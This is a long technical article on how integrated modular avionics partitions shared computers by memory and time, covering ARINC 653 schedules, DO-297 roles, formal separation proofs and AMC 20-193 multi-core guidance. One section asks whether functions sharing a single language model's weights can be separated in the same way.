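# Partitioning in integrated modular avionics, and whether functions sharing one AI model can be separated in the same way

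## Why aircraft functions came to share computers, and what partitioning must guarantee

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) is an aircraft design in which several functions share computers and networks. A function is a job the aircraft's electronics do, such as holding a heading, managing engine thrust or logging faults for the maintenance crew. Functions differ in criticality, which is how severe the consequences are if one fails or misbehaves. A fault in the flight controls can destroy the aircraft, while a fault in the maintenance log wastes a mechanic's time. Regulators allow both functions on one computer if the manufacturer can show that neither can disturb the other beyond a stated bound. The main technique for ensuring this is partitioning, which gives each application a protected share of memory, processor time and input/output.

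A similar problem arises when one AI model does several jobs, some trivial and some serious. Aviation has been certifying shared computers since the 1990s and has worked out in detail what someone must prove before critical and unimportant functions can run on the same computer.

### One computer for each function

In the older arrangement, which engineers call a federated architecture, the autopilot, the flight management system, the displays and the yaw damper (which suppresses side-to-side swinging of the nose) each have their own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, identifies natural fault containment as the great advantage of this arrangement. A fault in one function's computer or software is unlikely to reach another function, because the two share very little. They do exchange data, but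 a designer can build the receiving function to detect and tolerate an erratic source.

The disadvantage is the amount of hardware. Processors fail, so most functions need several copies of their computer. Rushby gave the typical numbers: four or more copies for primary flight control and displays, three for the autopilot and automatic landing, two for flight management and yaw damping, and one for the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust. The major functions of a large transport aircraft could need as many as 50 processors. Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006) put the total for a large jet at up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes. Every box adds weight, takes up space, draws power, and needs cooling and eventually repair. Each function also tends to run on a type of computer found nowhere else on the aircraft, so developers have to pay to write and certify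 software separately for each type.

This duplication provides less resilience than one might expect, because a working processor in the flight management system cannot replace a failed one in the autopilot. Rushby noted that a single faulty processor in any function may be enough to prevent takeoff. On a shared platform, any working processor could in principle support whichever function needs it.

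### The move to shared computers

The Boeing 777, introduced in 1995, was the first airliner with an integrated modular system. According to Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003), the aircraft's Honeywell-built Airplane Information Management System used two cabinets to run ten functions, including flight management, the primary displays, thrust management and central maintenance. Honeywell wrote the Apex operating system to stop these functions from corrupting each other's data, and it became the foundation of ARINC 653, the industry specification for partitioned operating systems. The cabinets also held spare copies of applications that could take over if one failed, so that airlines could put off repairs for days.

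Airbus used a more distributed design for the A380, which received its type certificates in December 2006. Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007) reported 22 hosted software functions and 30 replaceable modules, with about 11 suppliers writing the software. Airbus said the design halved the number of processor part numbers, which reduces the variety of spares an airline must stock but not necessarily the number of processors on the aircraft.

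Boeing went further towards a central computer with the 787. Aviation Today's *Boeing 787* (2005) described a common core system that would host up to 80 functions and replace more than 100 separate units, in an avionics suite 2,000 pounds (907 kg) lighter than earlier ones. These were Boeing's own figures, and the aircraft had not yet flown. Honeywell's flight control electronics still had their own cabinets and conditioned their own power, which a Honeywell director attributed to the very high criticality of the flight control system. On the A380, the flight management software also had its own computer. Although manufacturers can partition a computer, they have decided function by function what to put on it.

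### Assurance levels

The work needed to justify a piece of airborne software depends on what its failure could cause. The software standard DO-178C, like its predecessor DO-178B, has five levels. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) lists the failure effect for each: catastrophic for Level A, hazardous or severe for B, major for C, minor for D, and no effect for E. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives examples for the top three levels: flight controls and the autopilot for A, braking systems for B, and flight management systems for C. Current guidance calls the level of a particular software or hardware item its item development assurance level, or IDAL.

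An assurance level measures how rigorously software was developed and does not directly measure how often it will fail. Engineers can estimate a hardware part's failure rate from its service record, but a design error has no such rate, because it is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure only under particular conditions. In response to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, the European aviation regulator, EASA, explained that for development errors it translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. Developers must support that confidence with evidence. Under DO-178C, every line of code must trace back to a requirement and every requirement needs a test, with stricter demands at higher levels.

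### Why sharing would push every function to the highest level

In a federated aircraft, the damage from a faulty function mostly stays within that function, so its assurance level can be based on its own criticality. This no longer holds when functions share a computer. Suppose that a maintenance function, developed to Level D, runs on the same processor as a Level A function, with nothing separating them. A bug in the maintenance code could overwrite the critical function's memory or keep it from using the processor. The maintenance code can now contribute to a catastrophe, which a Level D process is not meant to rule out. Rushby argued that the manufacturer can either assure every function that shares the resource to the level of the most critical one, or use partitioning to stop faults from spreading from the less assured functions to the more critical ones. The first option defeats much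 of the purpose of IMA, because the cost of the extra assurance cancels the savings in hardware.

The same reasoning applies inside a single function. Without internal partitions, all the software in an autopilot is likely to need Level A treatment, which discourages developers from adding anything inessential. Rushby pointed out that some of the features left out as a result, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot, could have made the aircraft safer. He considered a one-way partition that would protect the main component from these supporting features but not the reverse. He thought the idea was probably moot, because other arrangements, such as two major functions on one processor in a small aircraft, need protection in both directions.

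Rushby argued that even when a design fault in a flight function is already serious, it matters whether the fault spreads, because aircraft certification depends on functions failing independently. For example, system designers ensure that a faulty autothrottle is serious but not catastrophic, provided that other functions keep working. If the fault spreads to the automatic landing function, that condition no longer holds, and the safety analysis based on it fails too.

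If a processor fails, every function on it stops, so designers would presumably not put two functions on one processor if losing both could be catastrophic. Functions that do share a processor still need partitioning, because a fault that spreads from one to another can make it do the wrong thing, which is often more dangerous than stopping. Rushby's example was the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Sharing can also create connections that designers overlook, for instance when two functions have separate processors but send their data over the same bus.

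Some engineers had suggested that functions could share resources without partitions if both already had Level A assurance. Rushby advised against this because a fault in one function can harm the other while leaving the first working perfectly, so tests of the first will not reveal it. It is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it does its intended job, and this is true well beyond aircraft.

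Partitioning deals only with the hazard that sharing a computer adds. It does not keep a function running when its processor fails. A function with its own computer would face that danger too, and the remedy is replication.

### Two gold standards

Rushby gave two criteria for how good a partition has to be, and called each a gold standard. The first is that the shared system should contain faults as well as an ideal system would. In the ideal system, every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines.

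Regulators have adopted much the same test. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), which describes one acceptable way to show compliance with the airworthiness rules, sets an objective for robust partitioning: isolation and independence equivalent to those of a federated system. This isolation should hold in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. The wording is broader than that of Rushby, who treated the containment of temporary hardware faults as a side benefit of partitioning.

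The first standard helps designers and certifiers, but it is of little use to a company that writes one of the functions, because the company needs a machine to test on and the ideal system exists only on paper. The second gold standard, which Rushby credited to engineers at Collins, an avionics manufacturer, therefore refers only to the real machine. Under this standard, software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in any other.

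A little notation shows why this is so useful. Write B(f, g) for the behaviour and timing of function f when the other partitions contain software g. The second standard requires that

B(f, g) = B(f, h) for any g and h.

Since h can be anything, including nothing, a developer can test f on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and the results will still hold when other companies' software is added, even if that software is faulty. If each of the 22 functions on an A380 had two versions, there would be 2^22, or about 4.2 million, possible combinations, whereas testing each version by itself would take 44 campaigns. On the 777, as Aviation Today reported, the Level D maintenance function, the Level C flight deck communications and a Level A data gateway could share processing hardware and still be developed and verified independently. EASA calls the corresponding property composability,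 meaning that adding a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of an application already in place. An applicant whose system has this property can take credit for earlier verification instead of repeating it for each new application.

The equation is too strict for most real functions because they exchange data. The flight management system sends targets to the autopilot, and the autopilot should behave differently when the targets change. During testing, simple stand-ins can supply the expected data, but Rushby accepted that "unaffected" then needs a qualification to permit only the intended influences. He also accepted that his second standard needed more work before it could cover interacting partitions. One natural repair is to require equality only between cases in which f receives the same messages at the same times. g may then influence f only through those messages.

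Rushby (2001) argued in *Modular Certification* that, with partitioning in place, a faulty component can still harm a sound one, but only by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job incorrectly. To deal with both, he proposed that developers certify each function under explicit assumptions about its neighbours, including how those neighbours behave once they have failed. For example, a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, may use sensor readings from the engine controller. Its designers make it check that the readings are intact and recent, and do something safe if they stop. This reasoning works only if a failed engine controller cannot access the thrust reverser's private memory. The controller's own code cannot guarantee that, since a failed program may do anything, so the platform must enforce it from outside the functions it separates.

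### Space and time

The comparison with separate computers also shows what a partition must protect. Rushby distinguished two kinds of partitioning, one for each class of hazard that sharing introduces.

Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, whether in memory or in transit, and from commanding that partition's devices or actuators. The overflow on Phobos 1 was a failure of spatial partitioning.

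Temporal partitioning protects the service that a partition receives from shared resources such as the processor or a bus. A function stuck in an endless loop could keep another function from using the processor, even if it never touched that function's memory. Rushby's definition also covers the performance of the resource, the rate, latency and duration of scheduled access to it, and jitter, which is the variation in timing from one access to the next. A control loop designed to run every 20 milliseconds can become unstable if it sometimes runs late, even if every number it computes is correct. Temporal partitioning is harder when several processor cores run at once and compete for the same memory. EASA has separate guidance for this case in AMC 20-193.

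### What separation costs

Separate computers help contain faults, but they cost more. Rushby thought they also had a safety disadvantage, and his example was the autopilot and the autothrottle.

The autopilot controls pitch (the angle of the nose), and the autothrottle controls engine thrust. If the nose rises and thrust stays the same, the aircraft slows down; if thrust increases, it speeds up or climbs. Largely by historical accident, pitch and thrust were assigned to separate functions, with no higher function to coordinate them. Rushby quoted the flight-control engineer Lambregts, who described how the autothrottle's speed corrections kept upsetting the autopilot's flight path, and the autopilot's corrections upset the speed. Turbulence and windshear worsened the problem until tracking and ride quality became unacceptable. On older 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to its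 altitude hold mode. After difficult and costly work, designers of newer aircraft reduced the problem to an acceptable level for cruise flight, partly by making the autothrottle respond much more gently.

The Boeing 757 and 767 introduced another fix, a mode called flight level change, because the older modes for selecting an altitude or a vertical speed had never worked satisfactorily. But the new mode's logic relied on assumptions that held only for certain operations, and in several incidents it did not properly carry out the pilot's command. Rushby considered such patches one source of the many modes and submodes that confuse pilots, and he noted that investigators had attributed numerous fatal crashes to human-factors problems of this kind. He concluded that the federated architecture was a major obstacle to a more rational organisation of flight functions, and that IMA was the best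 hope of removing it.

His evidence here is expert testimony and incident history, not a measured comparison of the two architectures. Sharing a computer also does not solve the problem by itself. If a manufacturer moves the old autopilot and the old autothrottle into two partitions of one machine, they will conflict exactly as before. The manufacturer has to redesign the control functions, and sharing makes that easier because the functions no longer belong to different boxes. Still, the example shows that functions can be too separate, and that a good partition has to let them cooperate through channels the designers chose.

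### A language model as the shared resource

The functions in all these cases are programs that people wrote, each with its own code and data. Functions on a language model share much more, and explaining how much requires a few basic terms.

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a long series of layers. In simplified form, a layer takes a list x and computes

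y = F(Wx),

where W is a large table of numbers and F is a simple fixed operation. The numbers in W are the model's weights. The model learned them in training, and a large model has billions of them. The intermediate results, x and y, are called activations. They belong to one particular request, and the computer can discard them when the request is finished. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

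The context is everything the model receives for one request, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier messages. The weights stay the same between requests, so in ordinary use the context turns a general model into a summariser or a translator. Servers usually process requests in batches, because fetching the weights from memory takes time and one fetch can serve the whole batch. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a narrower set of examples. If it changes them from W to W + D, every function that runs on that copy of the model uses W + D, whichever function the training was for.

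Suppose a hospital uses one AI model both to summarise letters from other clinics and to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The second function is far more critical. On an aircraft computer, each function would have its own program in its own region of memory, and the hardware would block either program from writing to the other's region. In the model, both functions use the same weights, and no region holds only the prescription checker.

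For a hospital's prescription checker and letter summariser that share learned weights to have a guarantee comparable to aircraft partitioning, Rushby's second standard would require the checker to behave the same way whatever the summariser is processing and whatever fine-tuning someone does to improve the summaries. If nobody can show this, his argument about levels applies to the hospital as it would to an aircraft without partitions, and the summariser needs the same assurance as the checker, which catches lethal prescriptions.

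## Dividing one processor by memory and time under ARINC 653

ARINC 653, the specification for partitioned operating systems, defines the calls an application can make to the operating system. It also defines the configuration tables that record which memory each partition receives, when it runs, which messages it can exchange and what happens after an error. A company called the integrator fills in these tables. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a study for the FAA, explained that each partition is meant to seem to have its own processor, which runs in periodic bursts.

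### Memory regions

Programs on a partitioned computer refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor's memory management unit converts to physical locations using a table. Each partition has its own table, so if the maintenance function and the flight control function both write to address 1000, the writes go to different places. An address with no entry in the table causes a hardware error, and nothing is written. The table also records whether the partition may read, write or execute the contents of each address, so the hardware can stop an application from overwriting program code.

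This protection works only if applications cannot change the tables. Processors such as the PowerPC, Krodel's example, therefore have a supervisor mode and a user mode, and only software in supervisor mode can change the tables and the timers. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode, while the applications run in user mode. Krodel advised against changing the tables after the system has started. He also wanted a separate tool to check them against the integrator's configuration, for example to find overlapping regions.

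An older application from a federated computer probably ran in supervisor mode and may contain a supervisor-only instruction on some rarely used path. Executing that instruction inside a partition makes the application fail. Ordinary tests may never reach it, so Krodel recommended searching the machine code.

He also reported on a manufacturer that tried a stress-test plan on its own partitioned system. The tests found no faults, but while preparing them, the engineers noticed an obscure way for a stack (the working memory that grows as functions call one another) to outgrow its space. They rearranged the memory so that the hardware would raise an error if this happened. The project also found that the PowerPC registers that hold memory boundaries had no parity check, so radiation at high altitude could flip a bit and corrupt a boundary undetected.

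### A repeating schedule

Next, the integrator divides the processor's time. ARINC 653 uses a fixed schedule called the major time frame, which repeats for as long as the computer runs. Each partition has one or more windows in the frame, and a timer interrupt ends every window on time. On a single-core processor, only one partition runs at a time.

Xen is an open-source hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, and it includes an ARINC 653 scheduler. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions, A, B and C. A needs 1 ms of processor time in every 5 ms, B needs 2 ms in every 6, and C needs 3 ms in every 10. These processor times are worst-case execution times, the longest each partition's software can take on this hardware.

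The frame lasts 30 ms, the least common multiple of 5, 6 and 10, so that the whole pattern can repeat. In one frame A runs six times, B five times and C three times. The total is

6 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 25 ms,

which leaves 5 ms unused. One valid layout is:

| Partition | Windows (ms) | Deadlines (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| B | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 |
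| C | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Unused | 9–10, 17–18, 27–30 | |

Every window in the table starts after its period begins and ends before its deadline, and no two windows overlap. The smallest margin before a deadline is 2 ms, in B's third period, which runs from 12 to 18 ms and has a window ending at 16 ms.

The schedule meets every deadline, but A does not start at even intervals. It starts at 0, 6, 10, 16, 20 and 26 ms, so the gaps alternate between 6 and 4 ms. The integrator cannot remove this jitter for both A and B. If A started exactly every 5 ms and B exactly every 6 ms, B would have to start while A was still running at some point in each frame, because 5 and 6 have no common factor above 1. A's developers need to know about the jitter when they design their control loop.

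If B enters an endless loop in its second window, the timer stops it at 9 ms, and A and C run at 10 and 11 ms as usual.

Even a small overrun can make all of B's later jobs late. Suppose one job takes 2.5 ms instead of 2. B still has 0.5 ms of work left when its window closes at 9 ms, and it finishes this work at 14.5 ms, after its deadline of 12 ms. The next job then has only 1.5 ms of its window left and finishes late as well. If every later job takes its full 2 ms, B never catches up, because its windows contain no slack. B could have finished the first job in the unused millisecond from 9 to 10 ms, but the schedule does not give it that time. The overrun does not affect A or C.

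The 5 ms of unused time could hold a fourth function, D. If D needs 1 ms in every 10, it can run at 9, 17 and 27 ms without moving any other window. A function that needs 0.5 ms in every 5 would be harder to add. It would take only 3 of the 5 unused ms per frame, but A, B and C fill the first 5 ms. A different layout would work, but the integrator would have to move the existing windows and reconsider the timing of functions that had already passed their tests.

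Fixed windows also waste time when a partition has nothing to do. Krodel described a proposal to let low-priority work from other partitions use these idle periods. But when the original partition becomes active again, switching back to it takes time from its own window.

### Ports for permitted messages

Partitions cannot write to each other's memory, so they exchange data through ports. An application writes a message to a port, and the operating system carries it along a channel to a port in another partition. The integrator lists every channel in the configuration table. If a partition tries to use an unlisted channel, the operating system must refuse and log an error.

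A sampling port keeps only the latest message, while a queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them. Suppose that, in the schedule above, A sends C a message at the end of each of A's windows, and C reads its port at the start of each of its own. With a sampling port, C reads the messages from A's windows at 0, 10 and 20 ms but misses those from 6, 16 and 26 ms. That is fine for an airspeed reading, since C needs the newest value, but it would be wrong for a list of faults, where each message matters. A queuing port with room for two messages would deliver all six, as long as C empties it in every window.

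According to Krodel, a function sending data through a queue may have to wait when the queue is full, so a receiver that stops reading can hold up the sender. Setting a time limit on the wait limits the delay. A designer who sends data from a critical function to an unimportant one should therefore check what happens to the critical function when the other fails.

The simplest way for the operating system to implement ports is to have the kernel copy each message from one partition's memory to the other's. For large messages, some systems avoid copying by changing the memory tables so that the receiver can read the sender's buffer. One version changes the tables only when the receiver's attempt to read the buffer triggers a memory error. Krodel objected to that version because it has the memory management unit both enforce the separation and make exceptions to it, and he thought the unit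 should have only one job.

### Errors and the health monitor

The health monitor is the part of the operating system that responds to faults. For each kind of error, the integrator's table lists the response and the level that handles it. The three levels are the process (one task inside a partition), the partition, and the module (the computer with everything on it). Responses include logging the error, restarting a process or a partition, shutting a partition down and resetting the module.

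Partitioning includes rules about whose processor time is used to handle an error. Krodel explained that when a process or partition handles an error, it uses the window of the partition where the error occurred. In the example, B's looping job misses its deadline at 12 ms, while C is running. The operating system stores this event and delivers it when B's next window opens at 14 ms. Any recovery then uses B's time rather than C's, so B's next job may be late too.

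An error just before a window ends is awkward to handle. Suppose B divides by zero a few microseconds before 9 ms. In another FAA study, *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (2007), Krodel and Romanski recommended that the operating system put off handling such an error until B runs again. If the operating system cannot do this, the integrator has to allow for the delay in the timing margins.

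A badly chosen response can also spread a fault that the partition had contained. If the table specifies a module reset whenever the maintenance function crashes, a fault in that Level D program can interrupt the flight controls. It is sometimes better to switch to a second configuration table, in which a simpler program replaces the faulty one. Krodel called this a "get-me-home mode". The integrator has to design and test both schedules in advance.

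### Who does what under DO-297

On a federated aircraft, one supplier could usually deliver a box with its software and take responsibility for both. IMA splits this work among companies, some of them competitors. DO-297, guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2005, sets out how to divide the work.

The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* summarises the four main tasks in DO-297, which it accepts with some additions. The platform supplier builds the computer and its operating system and documents the limits on how other companies may use them. Each application supplier then states what its software needs and shows that the software stays within those limits. The integrator shows that all the applications together stay within the limits, and that the configuration gives each application what its supplier requested. The fourth task, installing the system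 on the aircraft, is much the same as for a federated design.

Krodel and Romanski treated the operating system supplier as a separate party, because manufacturers can buy this software off the shelf. They used "commitment" for any assumption or guarantee that comes with one party's component and that another party must observe. In the example, the integrator commits to giving A 1 ms in every 5 ms, along with certain memory and ports. A's supplier commits to needing no more, then tests A alone on the real platform with exactly these settings. Later the integrator loads all the applications and tests how they interact, including whether messages arrive on time.

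If the platform is composable, the integrator should not need to repeat A's internal tests. But Krodel and Romanski warned that the integrator may still have to rerun some of them on the fully loaded computer.

The integrator must also look for hazards that no single supplier can see, such as two functions that should not fail together sharing one platform. Krodel and Romanski gave the example of air traffic control communications and flight management, which can stand in for each other in an emergency.

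DO-297 describes a method of building up approval piece by piece, which it calls incremental acceptance. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) quotes DO-297's definition of the method as a process for obtaining credit towards certification by finding that a module or application meets specific requirements. The credit is partial. For example, an FAA authorisation for IMA hardware does not approve any aircraft function or permit installation.

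According to Krodel, partitioning saves recertification work when a change stays inside one partition, leaves other partitions' memory alone and does not alter process timing or the major frame. Suppose B's supplier fixes a bug, and the new version still fits in 2 ms and uses the same memory and ports. The supplier tests B again and the integrator checks B's connections, but A and C keep their earlier certification credit.

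If the new version needs 3 ms instead, B takes 15 ms per frame and the total rises to exactly 30 ms, leaving no time for the processor to switch between partitions. Even if switching took no time, the integrator would have to move other windows. Every worst-case execution time depends on the hardware, so changing the processor means reconsidering each supplier's timing evidence.

Reuse also requires the aircraft to run the configuration that the companies tested. Krodel and Romanski noted that the configuration may be several thousand lines long and that software tools translate it into the binary form the computer uses. Someone must verify this translation by qualifying the tool or checking its output. When mechanics load new software, the loader must compare what it has installed with the approved list.

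### Why compliance is not enough

Krodel concluded that using ARINC 653 "does not mean the RTOS [real-time operating system] is safe". The specification describes how the operating system should behave towards applications and leaves much of its internal design to the supplier. An operating system can pass a conformity test, which checks that the calls work as specified, and still let partitions affect each other in other ways.

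One such way is through the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor that keeps copies of recently used data and is shared by all partitions. Krodel imagined four partitions, each with a window of 25 ms in a 100 ms frame. The first three normally run small loops and use little of the cache, so most of the fourth's data stays there and the fourth finishes on time. Then the third partition changes mode and works through a large amount of data, which pushes out the fourth's data. The fourth must now fetch its data from slower memory and misses its deadline, even though no partition has written to another's memory or run outside its window.

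The same thing could happen when D is added at 9 ms in the earlier schedule. A still starts at 10 ms, but D may have displaced A's data from the cache. If the supplier measured A's 1 ms with that data in the cache, the measurement no longer holds, even though A's line in the table is unchanged.

Krodel listed four remedies, all of which cost time:

- Turning the cache off makes timing predictable but slows every partition severely.
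- A margin in each window can allow for a completely cold cache. If refilling it took 0.2 ms, A would lose a fifth of its window and C a fifteenth.
- Flushing the cache at each switch copies any changed data back to main memory and gives the next partition a clean start. The time this takes varies with the amount of changed data.
- Invalidating the cache takes a single instruction, but it is safe only if the system has already written every change to main memory.

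Interrupts are another problem, because a device that only B uses may interrupt the processor during A's window and take some of A's time. ARINC 653 recommends that applications check their devices at planned times instead, but Krodel noted that some systems use interrupts anyway. In some systems, the clock's counter also eventually overflows, and the operating system must then correct every stored delay, which takes time from whichever partition is running.

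The Xen Project states that ARINC 653's goal of isolation extends to the cache and any other resource that partitions compete for. A fixed schedule does not achieve this by itself, so the supplier also has to find each resource that carries state from one window to the next, and either clear it or bound its effect.

Krodel and Romanski recommended doing this with a tree of vulnerabilities. The top of the tree is a violation of partitioning, and each branch shows in more detail how one could happen, until it reaches a requirement that prevents it. Engineers then test these requirements on the assumption that the code in a partition may have been written to break out of it. A tree makes gaps easier to spot than a list does, but it will still be missing any channel that nobody thought of.

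### Proofs of separation

Tests cover only some of the programs a partition might contain, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them if it describes the system correctly. The main idea behind such proofs came from computer security, where Goguen and Meseguer introduced a property called noninterference to show that secret information cannot leak from one user to another.

Let w be a sequence of instructions from several programs. Let P(w, u) be the same sequence with all of program u's instructions removed, and let O(w, v) be everything that program v can observe after the sequence has run. Then u does not interfere with v if

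O(w, v) = O(P(w, u), v) for every sequence w.

The system looks the same to v whether or not u ran. This condition is close to Rushby's second gold standard, but it applies to single instructions.

Krodel described a shortcut that would violate this equation. When the processor switches partitions, the operating system normally saves one partition's registers and loads the other's. To save time, it may skip the registers for decimal arithmetic if the next partition does not use them. The next partition could then read values that the previous one left there. Removing the first partition's instructions from w would therefore change what the second could read from those registers.

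Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, adapted noninterference for NASA. He found the plain version too strict for aircraft, because partitions are supposed to exchange messages. He could have exempted those messages, but he worried that the exemptions would let too much through. Instead he compared the shared computer with an imaginary federated system running the same applications. Partitioning holds if the shared computer can produce only behaviour that the federated system could also produce.

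This definition permits some improper sharing if it never changes the outcome. Di Vito therefore combined it with a more detailed model of the computer's internal resources and access to them. He wrote the models in the language of PVS, a proof-checking program, for designs ranging from a simple baseline to one in which partitions exchange messages. His models cover spatial partitioning but not time partitioning.

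Separation is easier to prove when the code that enforces it is small, so separation kernels do little except divide a machine into partitions and control the channels between them. Krodel reported that the US National Security Agency limited this code to 4,000 lines for the highest level of security certification, because the effort of formal analysis grows faster than the size of the program.

The best-known proofs for a working kernel concern seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification. In 2013 they proved that seL4 with a fixed partition schedule satisfies a form of noninterference that allows information to flow along approved channels, which addresses Di Vito's objection to the original property. This proof applies to the C code itself, whereas Di Vito's applies to a model of a design.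 It still assumes that the hardware works as described, and it restricts how the system may use devices and interrupts.

The seL4 noninterference proof also excludes timing, so it would not rule out Krodel's cache example. Security methods may not solve this problem, since Krodel noted that security engineers may randomize timing to stop programs from signalling to each other, while a flight control loop needs predictable timing. An applicant still has to show by analysis and measurement how much one partition can delay another through the cache.

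## What AMC 20-193 requires when several cores run at once

On a single core, partition B's new 3 ms version would leave no spare time in the 30 ms frame. A multi-core processor, which has two or more cores on one chip, seems to solve this problem. If the integrator moves B to a second core, B takes 15 ms of every 30 ms there, and A and C together take 15 ms on the first core, so each core is idle half the time.

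But A's supplier measured the 1 ms with no other software running. On the new chip, A and B run simultaneously and fetch data from the same main memory. Suppose A makes 10,000 memory requests in each job, and each one waits an extra 30 nanoseconds behind a request from B. The delays add up to 0.3 ms, so A needs 1.3 ms and overruns its window.

The fixed schedule cannot prevent this. The timer that protected A from B's endless loop now cuts A off before it has finished, even though A is working correctly. Clearing the cache between windows does not help either, because B can keep filling a shared cache throughout A's window. The integrator could avoid interference by never running two applications at once, but this gives up the extra processing capacity, as Aventini, Degot and other engineers at Airbus Helicopters pointed out in *The Multicore Conundrum*.

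Interference can also affect data. Requests from the cores pass through an interconnect, the circuitry that links the cores to memory and devices and sets the priority of each request. The FAA's advisory circular *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) warns that this prioritization can change the order of transactions and make data inconsistent.

### From a position paper to official guidance

*Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM introduced the first multi-core processor in 2001, but that about 20 years passed before such chips flew in aircraft. Chipmakers design mainly for phones, cars and data centres, so avionics companies have little influence over the designs.

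The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of regulatory officials, published the position paper CAST-32 in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016. Neither version was official guidance. EASA also applied a standard set of conditions, called a certification review item, to projects that used two or more cores (Aviation Today, *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year*, 2020).

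EASA and the FAA then worked on a common text. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2020-09* (2022), 20 organisations and authorities sent 229 comments on a package that also covered lightning and strong radio fields, and none disagreed with the proposal as a whole. EASA published AMC 20-193 in January 2022, and the FAA published the matching AC 20-193 in January 2024.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes an acceptable means of compliance, and an applicant may propose another if it is equally safe and EASA approves it. The FAA states that its circular does not have the force of law either. Even so, Sharp and colleagues call AMC 20-193 the de facto means of compliance in civil aviation and report that the UK's military regulator now expects applicants to use it too.

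AMC 20-193 applies when at least two cores are active and either the hardware or at least one application has an assurance level of A, B or C. It exempts cores that run in lockstep, which execute the same software on the same inputs so that the system can compare their outputs. The UK CAA (2020), the British civil aviation regulator, explained in its comments on the draft that lockstep chips lack the shared memory and cache that could cause interference. If interference did occur, the comparison would reveal it. The guidance also exempts cores that communicate only over conventional aircraft data buses.

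### The objectives

The ten objectives roughly follow the course of a project. EASA and the FAA apply them according to the highest assurance level on the chip:

| Objective | What the applicant does | Level A or B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | Identifies the processor, cores, software and tools | Yes | Yes |
| Planning 2 | Describes the shared resources and how to control their use | Yes | Yes |
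| Resource usage 1 | Documents the configuration settings | Yes | Yes |
| Resource usage 2 | Guards against accidental changes to critical settings | Under separate hardware guidance | No |
| Resource usage 3 | Identifies interference channels and verifies their mitigation | Yes | Optional in some cases |
| Resource usage 4 | Shows that demand stays within capacity | Yes | No |
| Software 1 | Verifies that the software works and finishes on time | Yes | Yes |
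| Software 2 | Verifies data and control coupling | Yes | Yes |
| Error handling 1 | Detects failures in the processor and contains their effects | Yes | No |
| Accomplishment summary 1 | Documents how the project met the objectives | Yes | Yes |

If five Level C applications share a chip and the integrator adds one at Level B, the applicant must meet the requirements in the A or B column for the whole chip. These include the two on capacity and error handling, which did not apply before.

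At the planning stage, the applicant names the exact processor, the number of active cores, the platform software and the tools for developing and verifying it. On an IMA platform, the applicant can leave the hosted applications off this list. The applicant also states how the software uses the cores. In an asymmetric design, each core has its own operating system. In a symmetric design, one operating system controls all the cores and may move tasks between them. Bound multi-processing also uses a single operating system but ties tasks to particular cores. Sharp and colleagues expect most applicants to choose an asymmetric design with a hypervisor, partly because it lets them reuse existing software.

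They suggest that assessors also ask at this stage how the applicant turns off any core that is meant to be off, and how anyone would notice if it came on. Another question is whether one core has better access to memory than the others. If so, an execution time that a supplier measured on one core may not hold on another.

The second planning objective covers the resources that applications share and any hardware features that can change the processor's behaviour while it runs. For example, some chips slow down to save energy or avoid overheating. If a core drops from 1.5 GHz to 1 GHz, a calculation that took 1 ms takes 1.5 ms, which could make a flight control loop miss its deadline. Sharp and colleagues note that Intel's Management Engine, a controller built into the chip, can reduce a core's speed without involving any other software.

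The applicant then records the configuration settings that the system needs to work correctly and on time, including which cores are active, how fast they run, how the processor divides the cache, and which requests have priority on the interconnect. At levels A and B, under separate hardware guidance (AMC 20-152A), the applicant should also plan for accidental changes to the critical settings.

Deliberate changes to a processor can also slow down the software running on it. Sharp and colleagues gave the example of Spectre, a security weakness in many processors. Manufacturers fixed it by updating the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, which made processing significantly slower. On an aircraft, a similar update could invalidate the execution times of every application on the chip.

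An interference channel is a property of the platform through which one application can affect another. The applicant identifies the channels that could affect the hosted software, chooses mitigations and verifies that they work. The applicant must do the same for any channel discovered later in the project.

A channel needs no mitigation if it cannot affect the software in the intended final configuration. For instance, applications cannot compete for a network controller that only one of them uses. But Sharp and colleagues warn that a chip may contain undocumented functions that cause interference. They recommend that assessors ask how the applicant became confident that the analysis was complete enough.

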